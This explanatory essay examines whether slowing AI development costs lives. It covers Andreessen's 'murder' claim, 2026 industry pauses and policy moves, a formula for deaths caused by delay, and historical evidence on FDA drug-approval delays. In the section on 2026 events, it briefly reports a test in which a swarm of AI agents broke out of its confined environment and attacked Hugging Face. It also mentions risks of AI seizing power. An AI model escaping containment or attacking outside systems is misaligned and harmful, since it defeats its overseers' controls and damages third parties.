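# Does slowing AI development cause harm?

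## What does it mean to say that slowing AI costs lives?

Some advocates of fast AI development argue that slowing it costs lives, because people will die whom faster progress would have saved. A widely shared version of this argument comes from Marc Andreessen, a technology investor at the venture capital firm a16z. On 16 October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay that praises technology and attacks efforts to regulate it. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes in a passage quoted by 404 Media. He then calls deaths "that were preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" "a form of murder".

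The lines just before this are milder. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) has the wording: AI can save lives "if we let it", and medicine is in "the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. The deaths he has in mind, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, include those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. That is an odd assortment. Software that brakes a car in time, a model that helps to design a vaccine and a system that tells a soldier whom not to shoot are different products, often from different developers, and slowing one of them need not slow the others. (A commentator at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine at all.)

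The word "deceleration" also covers more than pauses. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) paraphrased the charge as one against any "pause", but a company that spends an extra month on testing also decelerates AI, as does, very slightly, an engineer who resigns. The argument is still circulating. On 1 January 2026, a16z reposted its founders' conversation about the essay (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), with a link to the full text.

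### Three claims in two sentences

Andreessen's two sentences combine claims about numbers, harm and killing. A person can accept the claim about numbers and reject the other two.

The *cost claim* is that some people will die under a delay who would otherwise have lived. It depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the delay, and evidence can bear on it. The claim is true only if the AI can prevent deaths, someone uses it to do so, and the delay changes when they do. Suppose a laboratory finishes a drug-discovery model in May instead of March, and doctors therefore get the resulting drug two months later. People who die in those two months, and whom the drug would have saved, die because of the delay. But if the drug would have waited until May for clinical trials anyway, the delay causes no deaths.

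Saying that a delay "costs lives" leaves open whether the same delay saves other people. Suppose that a delay leads to the deaths of a thousand patients but averts an accident that would have killed ten thousand people. It is true that this delay "cost lives", but anyone told only that would get the wrong idea of its total effect. If Andreessen's sentence means only that some people will die because of a delay, it is plausible for many delays, since about 170,000 people die every day and AI would need to save only a few of them. It is a very strong claim if it means that any deceleration raises the total number of deaths, because he would then have to show that no slowdown prevents more deaths than it adds.

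The *harm claim* is that whoever causes the delay harms the people who die. Counting deaths can't establish this without a view about what harm is. When a company postpones its next model, the delay makes a patient with an untreatable cancer no worse off than she was the day before, but she may be much worse off than she would have been if the company had pressed on. The harm claim requires that the second comparison be the one that counts, at least in cases like hers. It also requires attributing the harm to someone, which is difficult when a delay results from hundreds of separate decisions, none of which would have been enough without the others.

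The *killing claim* is that causing the delay is morally like killing those people. Anyone who makes this claim has to deal with the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think pushing a stranger into a river is worse than failing to throw him a rope, even though he drowns either way. Stopping a bystander who is about to throw the rope is harder to classify, and some ways of slowing AI look more like that. Andreessen goes further by using the word "murder", which in law and ordinary speech means killing that is both deliberate and unjustified. Someone who slows AI to prevent a disaster doesn't want anyone to die and believes she is justified. Andreessen may have written "a form of" to soften the word. It seems fairest to read him as making the killing claim and using "murder" for emphasis.

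Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts something very close to the cost claim but still wants a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he grants that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This forecast comes from someone who sells AI, and it is a very favourable premise for Andreessen's argument. Amodei's position is consistent, and he would have to give it up only if the cost claim implied the killing claim, or if the lives lost to a delay outnumbered those it protected.

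### The dispute in 2026

In 2023, when a well-known open letter asked for a pause in AI development, many technology leaders disagreed. Amodei still thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so nobody could say what to do with the extra time. By 2026 he thought the time for a slowdown had come, and others agreed. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work, and that in late July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said they might have to tap the brakes voluntarily so that society could catch up. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace development.

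Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, and he gave two reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had sharply sped up progress. The second was that during a test at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had broken out of its confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down*, Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, while the technology investor David Sacks questioned his motives.

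President Trump rejected the call within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*) and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to competition with China and a wish to keep the United States dominant. This objection is separate from Andreessen's. If Trump is right, slowing down is a mistake even if AI never cures anybody, but slowing down could still lead to deaths if he is wrong about China.

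On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Pressure for something firmer has grown since. *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of the 2,140 American adults in a poll published in October by AP and the research centre NORC said AI was developing too quickly. In the November midterm elections the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Neither poll shows what respondents would give up for a slower pace, and someone who thinks AI is developing too quickly may still want a new cancer drug next year.

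Then on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, and he asked Congress for binding rules. Hours later Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how far AI should surpass people, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. Trump still maintains that nobody can put the brakes on AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), which also reports that his new AI task force met the companies in early December to discuss carrying out the accord. The accord's oversight committee is to meet by 31 January 2027.

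If the killing claim holds, it now applies to some of the people building AI, who believe in the technology's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he began as a biologist looking for treatments and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up that work more than anything else could. He disagrees with Andreessen about how dangerous the fast route is, and about how much of the danger a year or two of extra work would remove.

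### What the argument is about: AGI, superintelligence, catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition, but it roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. This second term can mislead in American documents from late 2026. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence", according to IBTimes UK, so a White House text on super intelligence may concern ordinary software.

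*Catastrophe risk* is the probability that advanced AI kills all or most people. Many of the figures in public debate are based on looser definitions. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that things go "really, really badly". Semafor's summary of the disasters he describes elsewhere includes AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression and individuals making biological weapons. Lasting repression would be very bad, but most people might survive it, so his 1 in 4 is not a catastrophe risk in the strict sense. Anyone comparing it with the number of deaths from delay has to say how much of it concerns deaths. Amodei also thinks the probability depends on how carefully people build AI, rather than being fixed. If he is right, a delay can change it.

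These terms matter here because the benefits people hope for require different levels of capability. Preventing car crashes does not require AGI, but curing most diseases in a decade may require AI close to or beyond that level, which is also where people worry about catastrophe. Slowing only the most capable systems would not affect many of Andreessen's examples, and would have the greatest effect on the largest promised medical advances.

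### Who hesitates, and how

Here, *hesitation* means any choice that makes AI arrive later than it could. A *pause* is one kind of hesitation, a deliberate halt in developing or deploying AI, whether voluntary or imposed by law. An *accelerationist* thinks AI should advance as fast as possible, or at least faster than it does now. Because hesitation is measured against the fastest possible progress, a company can hesitate even while it speeds up. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic announced the delay a few weeks after the estimate.

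The people who may be accused of costing lives by slowing AI differ greatly in how much their choices delay anything useful. They also differ in whether they withhold their own help or stop someone else from giving it.

A person might slow AI by declining to work on it. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, spent three years on the first stage of training models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", AFP reported. If an equally able colleague took over his work, his departure may have delayed AI by a few days or not at all. He also didn't prevent anyone else from working on it. Even someone who accepts that governments cause harm by slowing AI could reject the same claim about Coxon, since it would imply that he owed the world his labour in a particular field.

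A company that delays has more effect, though perhaps less than its size suggests. Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment with human values and intent. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But that closeness also limits the harm to patients, because if a rival would have a comparable model within a few months, Anthropic's delay makes them wait roughly that long at most. OpenAI also paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model, for a little more than two weeks according to The Indian Express, and the same reasoning applies. It doesn't apply if the companies all wait together, which is the kind of coordination Amodei is asking for. The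 claim that slowing AI leads to deaths therefore applies best to a slowdown that works as its supporters intend.

A funder who refuses a grant to an AI project withholds money that was hers to give, and the applicant can look for funding elsewhere. She will presumably spend the money on something else. The lives the project might have saved are then an opportunity cost, the benefit given up by choosing one option over another. We can't tell from the refusal alone whether what she funds instead will save more people or fewer.

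The case is different for a regulator, because a regulator stops people who are ready to go ahead. The rules that Amodei put to Congress include compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use their latest models to train new ones. Such a rule binds every company in the country, so no domestic rival can fill the gap. Imposing it looks much more like holding back a rescuer than Coxon's resignation does. But a regulator's job is to protect the public, and a test that catches a dangerous model prevents deaths that a count of delayed cures would leave out.

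A state that bans AI development goes furthest in stopping others from building it, but the effect on when cures arrive may be the hardest to predict. If other countries carry on, patients at home may get the same cures later from abroad, or not at all. Amodei fears that a country which refuses to build AI leaves it to authoritarian powers. He does want the US government to have the authority to halt development temporarily when a model becomes too powerful to contain easily. Some people would die during such a halt, before the delayed cures reached them. If a ban were permanent and other countries joined it, the cures would not be developed, and people would keep dying without them for as long as the ban held.

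## How is the death toll of a delay worked out?

About 170,000 people already die every day, or about 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts these deaths as part of the harm of never building superintelligence, which he thinks could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Saying that a day's pause would cause 170,000 deaths, and a year's pause 62 million, goes a step further.

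The count of 170,000 deaths a day is sound. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which tabulates United Nations figures, gives 62.4 million deaths for 2024, and Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), a page they keep up to date, gives 63 million for 2025. But the count is an upper limit on the toll of a delay, because a day's delay could lead to that many deaths only if AI would otherwise have prevented every death on Earth from its first day. Even Bostrom assumes only that rejuvenation would lower everyone's risk of dying to roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. At that level of risk, about 6 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would still die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes.

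We estimate the toll by multiplying the ceiling of 62 million deaths by the share of deaths that AI could prevent, the share of that benefit that the delay postpones, and the length of the postponement in years. Suppose AI could eventually prevent a fifth of all deaths, but half of those through software that nobody proposes to slow, such as automatic braking. A one-year pause on the most capable models would then delay AI's help with only the other half, a tenth of all deaths. If laboratories spend half of that year on testing they would have had to do later anyway, the treatments arrive only six months late. The toll is then 62 million × 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 3.1 million deaths, a twentieth of the ceiling. All three inputs are guesses, and doubling each would make the toll eight times as large.

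### The delay formula

One might expect the toll to depend on how quickly the treatments spread, but in the simplest case it doesn't. Let D be the number of deaths a year, a the share of them that the delayed technology eventually prevents, and d the number of years by which its whole adoption shifts. Then:

extra deaths = a × D × d

The reason is easiest to see on a graph of the share of deaths prevented each year. Without the delay, the line starts at zero, climbs as the technology spreads and levels off at a. The delay moves the same line d years to the right. In any given year, the vertical gap between the two lines, multiplied by D, is the number of extra deaths, so the total toll is D times the area between the lines. That area can be divided into thin horizontal strips. Each strip is d years long, because the delayed line reaches every level d years late, and the strips have a combined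 height of a. The area is therefore a × d, however quickly the line climbs.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord derives a more general result. If a whole curve of value moves earlier or later, the total changes by approximately the size of the shift times the difference between the curve's final height and its present height. Ord applies this to the value of humanity's entire future, but the same result holds for a drug, whose present height is zero because nobody is taking it yet.

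If a is 10 per cent and the delay lasts one year, the toll is 6.2 million deaths. If the treatments would have reached everyone overnight, all 6.2 million people die during the year of waiting. If adoption would have risen evenly over 20 years, the delay lowers the share of deaths prevented by half a percentage point for about two decades. That is roughly 310,000 extra deaths a year, which again add up to 6.2 million. The slow spread of new medicines therefore doesn't refute the claim that delay causes deaths. A slow rollout spreads the deaths over more years and makes them much harder to notice, but it doesn't reduce their number.

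The 6.2 million is a little low because D is growing. Ritchie and Mathieu explain that yearly deaths will keep rising as the world's population ages. Projections in Statistics Times rise from 64 million deaths in 2026 to 92 million in 2050. On those projections, if the 20-year rollout would have begun in 2027, a one-year delay causes about 7.6 million more deaths.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

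The formula works only if the technology's adoption runs its full course and the benefit then lasts. Suppose instead that ten years after the AI treatments would first have appeared, a different technology starts preventing the whole tenth of deaths at once. The delay makes no difference after that. Without the delay, the AI treatments would have been preventing 5 per cent of deaths by then, with an average of 4.75 per cent over the tenth year. With the delay, only the first nine years of the rollout take place, so the toll is the deaths the tenth year would have prevented, which is 4.75 per cent of 62 million. That is about 2.9 million, less than half of what the formula gives.

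The reply that something else would have come along reduces the toll only if that substitute still arrives on its original date. If its inventors were counting on the same AI, they may also finish a year late, in which case the toll goes back up to 6.2 million.

Another exception is a benefit that wears out. Imagine an antibiotic that works for 30 years before bacteria become resistant to it. If doctors start using it in 2031 instead of 2030, it fails in 2061 instead of 2060. With D constant, it saves as many people as before, but it saves patients in 2060 instead of patients in 2030. Ord similarly distinguishes between humanity ending on a fixed date and ending sooner because of faster progress. If AI could itself cause that end, a × D × d has to be weighed against the risk of catastrophe.

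The delayed line may also change shape. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) notes that when only some fields move ahead, the fields left behind are likely to hold them back. Conversely, if AI development stops for a year while biologists, hospitals and instrument makers carry on, AI developers could plausibly resume with better data and better-prepared customers and make up some of the lost time, which would bring the two lines closer together and reduce the toll.

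Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. In that case the treatments never arrive, d has no upper limit, and with a at 10 per cent the toll grows by 6.2 million every year. An estimate for a one-year pause should therefore include the probability that it lasts longer. Nobody has a good way of measuring that probability, but even a 5 per cent chance that the pause lasts 20 years adds almost a year to its expected length.

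### Would a decade's delay cost a billion lives?

Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI because he expects it to benefit people alive today, gives a much larger estimate. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2026) argues that a decade of delayed progress would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and age-related decline among people AI might otherwise have saved.

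At today's rate that is impossible. About 620 million people would die in ten years from all causes, including murders and car crashes, which fall outside Barnett's description, and 930 million is one and a half times that number. D is growing, but the UN projections still add up to only about 685 million deaths for 2026 to 2035. Even if AI prevented all of them, the total would be far from a billion.

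"Nearly a billion" would be about right if AI were eventually going to prevent practically every death and the decade of delay mostly affected people who would die around the middle of the century, since the same projections add up to about 924 million deaths between 2046 and 2055. These are odd assumptions for an argument about rapid medical advances, because the benefits have to be almost total and also a long way off. Barnett was more likely rounding up, and his "might" makes the claim tentative. With D at today's level, a decade's delay would lead to 310 million avoidable deaths if AI would have prevented half of all deaths, and 62 million if it would have prevented a tenth. Either would be an extraordinary loss, and enough to support his general point that long delays do great harm. But the size of the number still matters to his conclusion, because a policy that looks wrong at a billion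 deaths may look right at 62 million.

### Deaths or years of life?

Everybody dies once, so in the long run no delay adds to the number of deaths. The "extra deaths" in the formula are deaths that happen earlier than they would have without the delay. How much earlier seems important, but a count of deaths leaves it out. An 85-year-old saved from cancer by a new drug may die of heart disease three years later, while a child saved from malaria by a new vaccine may live another 65 years. If both die because of a delay, counting deaths treats the two losses as equal.

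The alternative is to count life-years, where one life-year is one year of life for one person. The toll in life-years is a × D × d multiplied by the average number of years each person would have gained. For the 6.2 million deaths in the example, the toll is 31 million life-years if the average gain is five years and 186 million if it is 30. The choice of unit will matter more as populations age. The United Nations expects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at 80 or older, compared with 17 per cent in 1995.

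Counting life-years instead of deaths makes the toll look smaller for ordinary medicine, but larger if AI leads to treatments for ageing itself. On Bostrom's assumptions, someone who dies the week before rejuvenation becomes available loses about 1,400 years, whether she is 30 or 90. He calculates in life-years and in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. This suits his argument, since nearly all of the benefit he describes comes from the long lives that rejuvenation would allow rather than from postponing deaths by a few years. It also makes his totals depend heavily on whether rejuvenation is possible, which is much less certain than whether AI can help find another cancer drug.

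A common objection to counting life-years is that it makes old people count for less. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people can value years of illness highly, so quality adjustments should be made with care. It doesn't show that losing three years is as bad as losing 65. It is safest to report both the number of deaths and the average number of years lost, because either figure can mislead on its own.

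### How much faster can AI make medicine?

Before a promising molecule found by an AI model can save anyone, researchers have to test it in cells and animals and then, usually, in three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s description of these phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. After that, a regulator has to approve the drug, factories have to make it and health services have to get it to patients.

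AI has sped up the beginning of this process. The best example is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI picked its biological target and designed the molecule. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that getting from the target to a candidate for preclinical testing took 18 months, instead of the three to four years traditional methods would have needed. In an early phase 2 trial, patients' lung capacity improved, more so at higher doses. But the trial had only 71 patients, at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*.

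Saving about two years is valuable, but the later stages take longer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for a cancer drug's three trial phases and a less than 5 per cent chance of passing all of them. Amodei forecasts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which would require much shorter trials, much better drug candidates, or both.

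The evidence on whether AI produces better drug candidates is mixed. The most widely cited figures come from Jayatunga and colleagues' analysis of drugs from companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* recounts that 21 of 24 such drugs succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 succeeded in phase 2, which is about normal. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing safe, predictable molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on biology that researchers often don't understand. The phase 1 advantage may also be partly due to caution, since many AI companies have worked on familiar targets, where safety problems are rarer.

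With only ten drugs, one more success would have raised the phase 2 rate to 50 per cent. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives newer, more encouraging figures, also based on limited data: a phase 2 rate of 45 per cent for companies built around AI, against 29 per cent for the industry. If that difference is real and lasts, the same number of phase 2 trials will produce about 50 per cent more successes. That would raise *a*, the share of deaths AI can prevent, without shortening any single trial.

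Individual results are mixed too. As of October 2026, the FDA had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, which is due for a decision in early 2027, and people in the industry dispute how much credit AI deserves for it. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a Verge Genomics candidate for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond an early trial.

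China has moved faster. In September its regulator conditionally approved mprosevir, a COVID-19 drug whose developers used AI to narrow more than 100 promising compounds to nine within days. According to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, the developers say they needed three and a half years from finding the candidate to finishing the trials. This shows the whole process can be quick, at least for a mild infection, where it is clear within weeks whether patients have recovered. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia has to run until some participants would have developed it without the drug.

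Long trials don't by themselves reduce the death toll of a delay. If AI arrives a year late, researchers find the drug a year late, start the trials a year late and finish them a year late, so the full formula still applies. A ten-year trial programme pushes the extra deaths ten years into the future, which can reduce the toll only by giving a substitute more time to appear.

A delay in AI may not harm patients if drugs are already queuing to be tested. Suppose a country's hospitals can test ten new drugs a year and 40 candidates are waiting. If AI supplies no new ones for a year, the hospitals still test ten and the queue shrinks to 30. Patients are worse off only if the missing candidates would have been better than the ones tested instead. The same applies if the bottleneck is a shortage of factories or nurses. Bostrom, who is very hopeful about superintelligence, doubts that AI just short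 of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach people worldwide.

In the discussion under his post, Barnett agrees that better medical AI alone wouldn't cure cancer or reverse ageing. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, because they depended on other industries that didn't exist yet, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He concludes that general-purpose AI, which could do the work of people throughout the economy, will help patients much more than specialised tools such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. If he is right, a pause that spares medical software but stops general-purpose models would still postpone most of the benefit. But helium plants and hospitals take years to build even with plenty of capable workers, so the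 rise in *a* could be slow. By his own argument, the benefits of a model that arrives a year earlier may then be delayed until such facilities are built.

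## What have past delays of new technologies cost?

Anyone estimating the harm from slowing AI has to guess how much good the AI would have done. With older technologies, economists can look back and measure at least some of that good. They have estimated the harm from delaying new drugs in the United States, a genetically modified rice and driverless cars.

### Drug approval after 1962

Before 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug unless the FDA decided within 180 days that the evidence of its safety was inadequate. That year, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the FDA's deadline, and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people. By the late 1960s, doctors abroad were using some new drugs months or years before Americans could get them, a gap that critics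 called the "drug lag".

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how the 1962 drug law affected the supply of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs containing a new chemical each year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Some of that fall might have happened without the law, so Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a statistical model in which the number of new drugs depended on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicts about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He concluded that the law caused the whole shortfall of about 25 a year.

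He estimated the cost in dollars, using consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay for a product and what they actually pay), and gave no number of deaths. He calculated that by 1970 Americans were losing $300 million to $400 million a year because of the missing drugs, and another $50 million because old drugs faced less competition. They were also wasting perhaps $100 million to $150 million less on drugs that didn't work, though he thought the true saving was under half of that. The net loss was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all their drug spending.

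The law could still have been worthwhile if it had mostly kept out bad drugs. Peltzman checked this against the American Medical Association's published evaluations. He classed 16 of the 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62 as doubtful or no better than an alternative, compared with 9 of the 94 introduced in 1964–70. The share fell by half, but the numbers were too small for him to rule out chance. His other comparisons, including hospitals' drug purchases and two states' drug lists for public assistance patients, showed no sign of better selection. He thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results.

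Critics doubted that the law caused the whole decline. The decline began some months before the law took effect, other countries saw something similar, and companies may have become more careful on their own after the thalidomide disaster. Peltzman's model does account for the fall before 1962, though it rests on only 15 years of data. His comparison with Britain is a better reply. The United States got 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Most of the drugs new to Britain came from companies that also sold a lot in the United States. If those companies had just become more careful after thalidomide, both countries should have lost new drugs to a similar extent. Britain instead pulled ahead, which suggests that the American law caused a good part of the decline.

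### From missing drugs to missing lives

Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, measured the health benefits of new drugs by deaths prevented rather than by sales, since sellers of worthless patent medicines had often made fortunes. He used mortality statistics and conversations with medical experts to estimate how far new drugs had reduced the death rate from each of 11 diseases since 1950. By his estimate, those drugs were preventing between 50 and 102 deaths a year for every 100,000 Americans by 1977.

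In a population of about 200 million, that is 100,000 to 204,000 deaths a year. By the delay formula, introducing all of these drugs a year later would have caused the same number of deaths in total. Spread over 27 years, this gives Gieringer's figure of 37,000 to 76,000 deaths per decade. The lower end drops to 32,000 without tuberculosis drugs, whose main breakthrough came before 1950. The FDA took an average of 8 to 19 months to approve important new drugs after its reforms around 1980, so he scaled the one-year result to those delays and got a final range of 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade.

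He weighed these losses against the drug accidents that strict approval may have prevented. He compared American casualties with those in countries that had looser rules, and estimated the number prevented at 5,000 per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, counting disabling injuries as well as deaths. Even his lowest figure for lives lost to delay is twice that worst case.

The comparison uses two different baselines. It measures lives lost against instant approval, but accidents prevented against foreign regulators, who also took time to review drugs. Instant approval would presumably have let through more dangerous drugs than those regulators did. But correcting this changes little. Congress's auditors found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States. If we use those figures for the delay, the range for lives lost becomes 16,000 to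 114,000.

A more serious problem is that, as Gieringer acknowledges, most of the drugs in his calculation reached the market before 1962, when approval was fairly quick. His range therefore estimates how many deaths a delay to drugs like these would have caused, not how many people died because of the 1962 law.

The calculation also assumes that approving a drug a year later means that patients everywhere start taking it a year later. Drugs for high blood pressure don't fit this well. Doctors made little use of them for years, and in the early 1960s only 11.9 per cent of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control. After a public education campaign in the early 1970s, surveys found 45 per cent or more. If the campaign would have taken place when it did anyway, earlier approval would have saved fewer people. High blood pressure and stroke account for more than 70 per cent of the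 lives in Gieringer's table, so this could reduce his total a great deal. (He also gives a reason why the total may be too low, which is that it leaves out drugs that companies never developed because of the rules.)

One of his examples avoids most of these difficulties. In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a heart drug, for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after researchers published a study showing that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate, some 4,000 to 5,800 people who might have lived died during those seven months. Doctors could already prescribe a similar drug, propranolol, which was sold for other conditions, but most were reluctant to use a drug in ways the FDA hadn't approved.

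Gieringer also gives a much larger figure for the same drug, 45,000 to 70,000 lives, by counting from 1974, when the first clinical evidence appeared that drugs of this type prevented second heart attacks. This figure is less convincing because nobody knew in 1974 that the evidence would hold up, and an agency that approved every drug at that stage would also have approved some that later proved useless or harmful. Claims about AI have the same problem, because once a technology has worked, it is easy to say that people should have adopted it as soon as it looked promising.

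### Thalidomide

The best-known case for delay is thalidomide, a tranquilliser that doctors in West Germany and elsewhere gave to pregnant women. About 10,000 babies were born with severely deformed limbs and other defects. The FDA had postponed its decision on the drug and still had not approved it when news of the birth defects arrived from Europe in 1961. Gieringer estimates that approval might have led to another 10,000 to 19,000 victims in the United States.

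He thinks the FDA was lucky. When scientists later gave thalidomide to animals, 13 of 22 experiments failed to show the effect, including those on the most common laboratory species, so further tests might well have cleared the drug. Americans were safe because Europeans had taken it first. He argues that if every country had been equally cautious, the disaster might have happened in America instead.

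Thalidomide is also weaker evidence for the 1962 law than its place in history suggests. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy and has since led to more deaths by reducing the supply of good drugs. They have a point about prevention, because the FDA kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, which already required evidence of safety. But the new law did tighten control over experimental drugs, and some American doctors had received thalidomide as an experimental drug.

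The thalidomide case shows that a delay can save lives if important information arrives in the meantime. With AI, that information could come from laboratory tests or from a system's early users. If all developers waited together, only tests could provide it, so a pause without good tests would offer little of the protection that Americans had in 1961.

Even long tests can miss dangerous side effects. The antibiotic chloramphenicol killed one in 25,000 to 50,000 patients, far too few for a normal trial to detect. Doctors recognised the side effects of practolol, a British heart drug, only after patients had taken it for a combined 250,000 years. Gieringer therefore wanted to let companies sell unapproved drugs with clear warnings, and have doctors watch for problems afterwards (a group of American patients later sued for access to unapproved drugs, and lost). He accepted that antibiotics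 might need tighter rules, because overusing them breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. The same exception would apply to any AI system that could injure people who never agreed to use it.

### Why regulators get more blame for a bad approval

An official who approves a dangerous drug will probably hear about it, while one who takes an extra year to approve a good drug will hear much less. Doctors can trace injuries to a dangerous drug, newspapers can interview the families and Congress can hold hearings. But the family of a man who died of a second heart attack in early 1981 had no reason to connect his death to the FDA. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *TPA Foot-Dragging Costs 30 Lives a Day* makes this argument about a drug that dissolves blood clots, and concludes that the FDA will nearly always err on the side of delay. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls the people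 who die because of such delays an "invisible graveyard".

This is a good reason to expect regulators to be too slow, but it doesn't show by how much, and other pressures push them to move faster. Drug companies lose money every month they wait, and they know whom to complain to. By 1979 Congress was holding hearings about the drug lag, and the FDA set up a faster route for important drugs. One drug that went through it, the arthritis treatment Oraflex, killed 11 Americans and 62 people in Britain, according to Gieringer's figures.

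The argument applies to a government agency with the power to hold back AI models, but not to the companies that make them. A company earns money by releasing a model early and loses customers by waiting, so evidence that the FDA has been too cautious doesn't show that AI developers are too cautious.

### Did faster drug approval save lives?

Most of the evidence above depends on imagining a faster FDA, but the FDA has actually been faster since the 1990s. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, drug companies pay fees, and in return the FDA promises to decide on most applications within six to ten months. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Its extreme upper limit on the harm was 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

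The researchers used data on sales, approval times and withdrawals to calculate an economic gain of $14 billion to $31 billion, then converted it into an equivalent number of life-years. The figures match a rate of one life-year for every $100,000. Drug companies received $7 billion to $11 billion of the gain as higher profits. Those profits are a real benefit, but they don't extend patients' lives, so the 140,000 to 310,000 life-years shouldn't be read as a count of time that patients gained.

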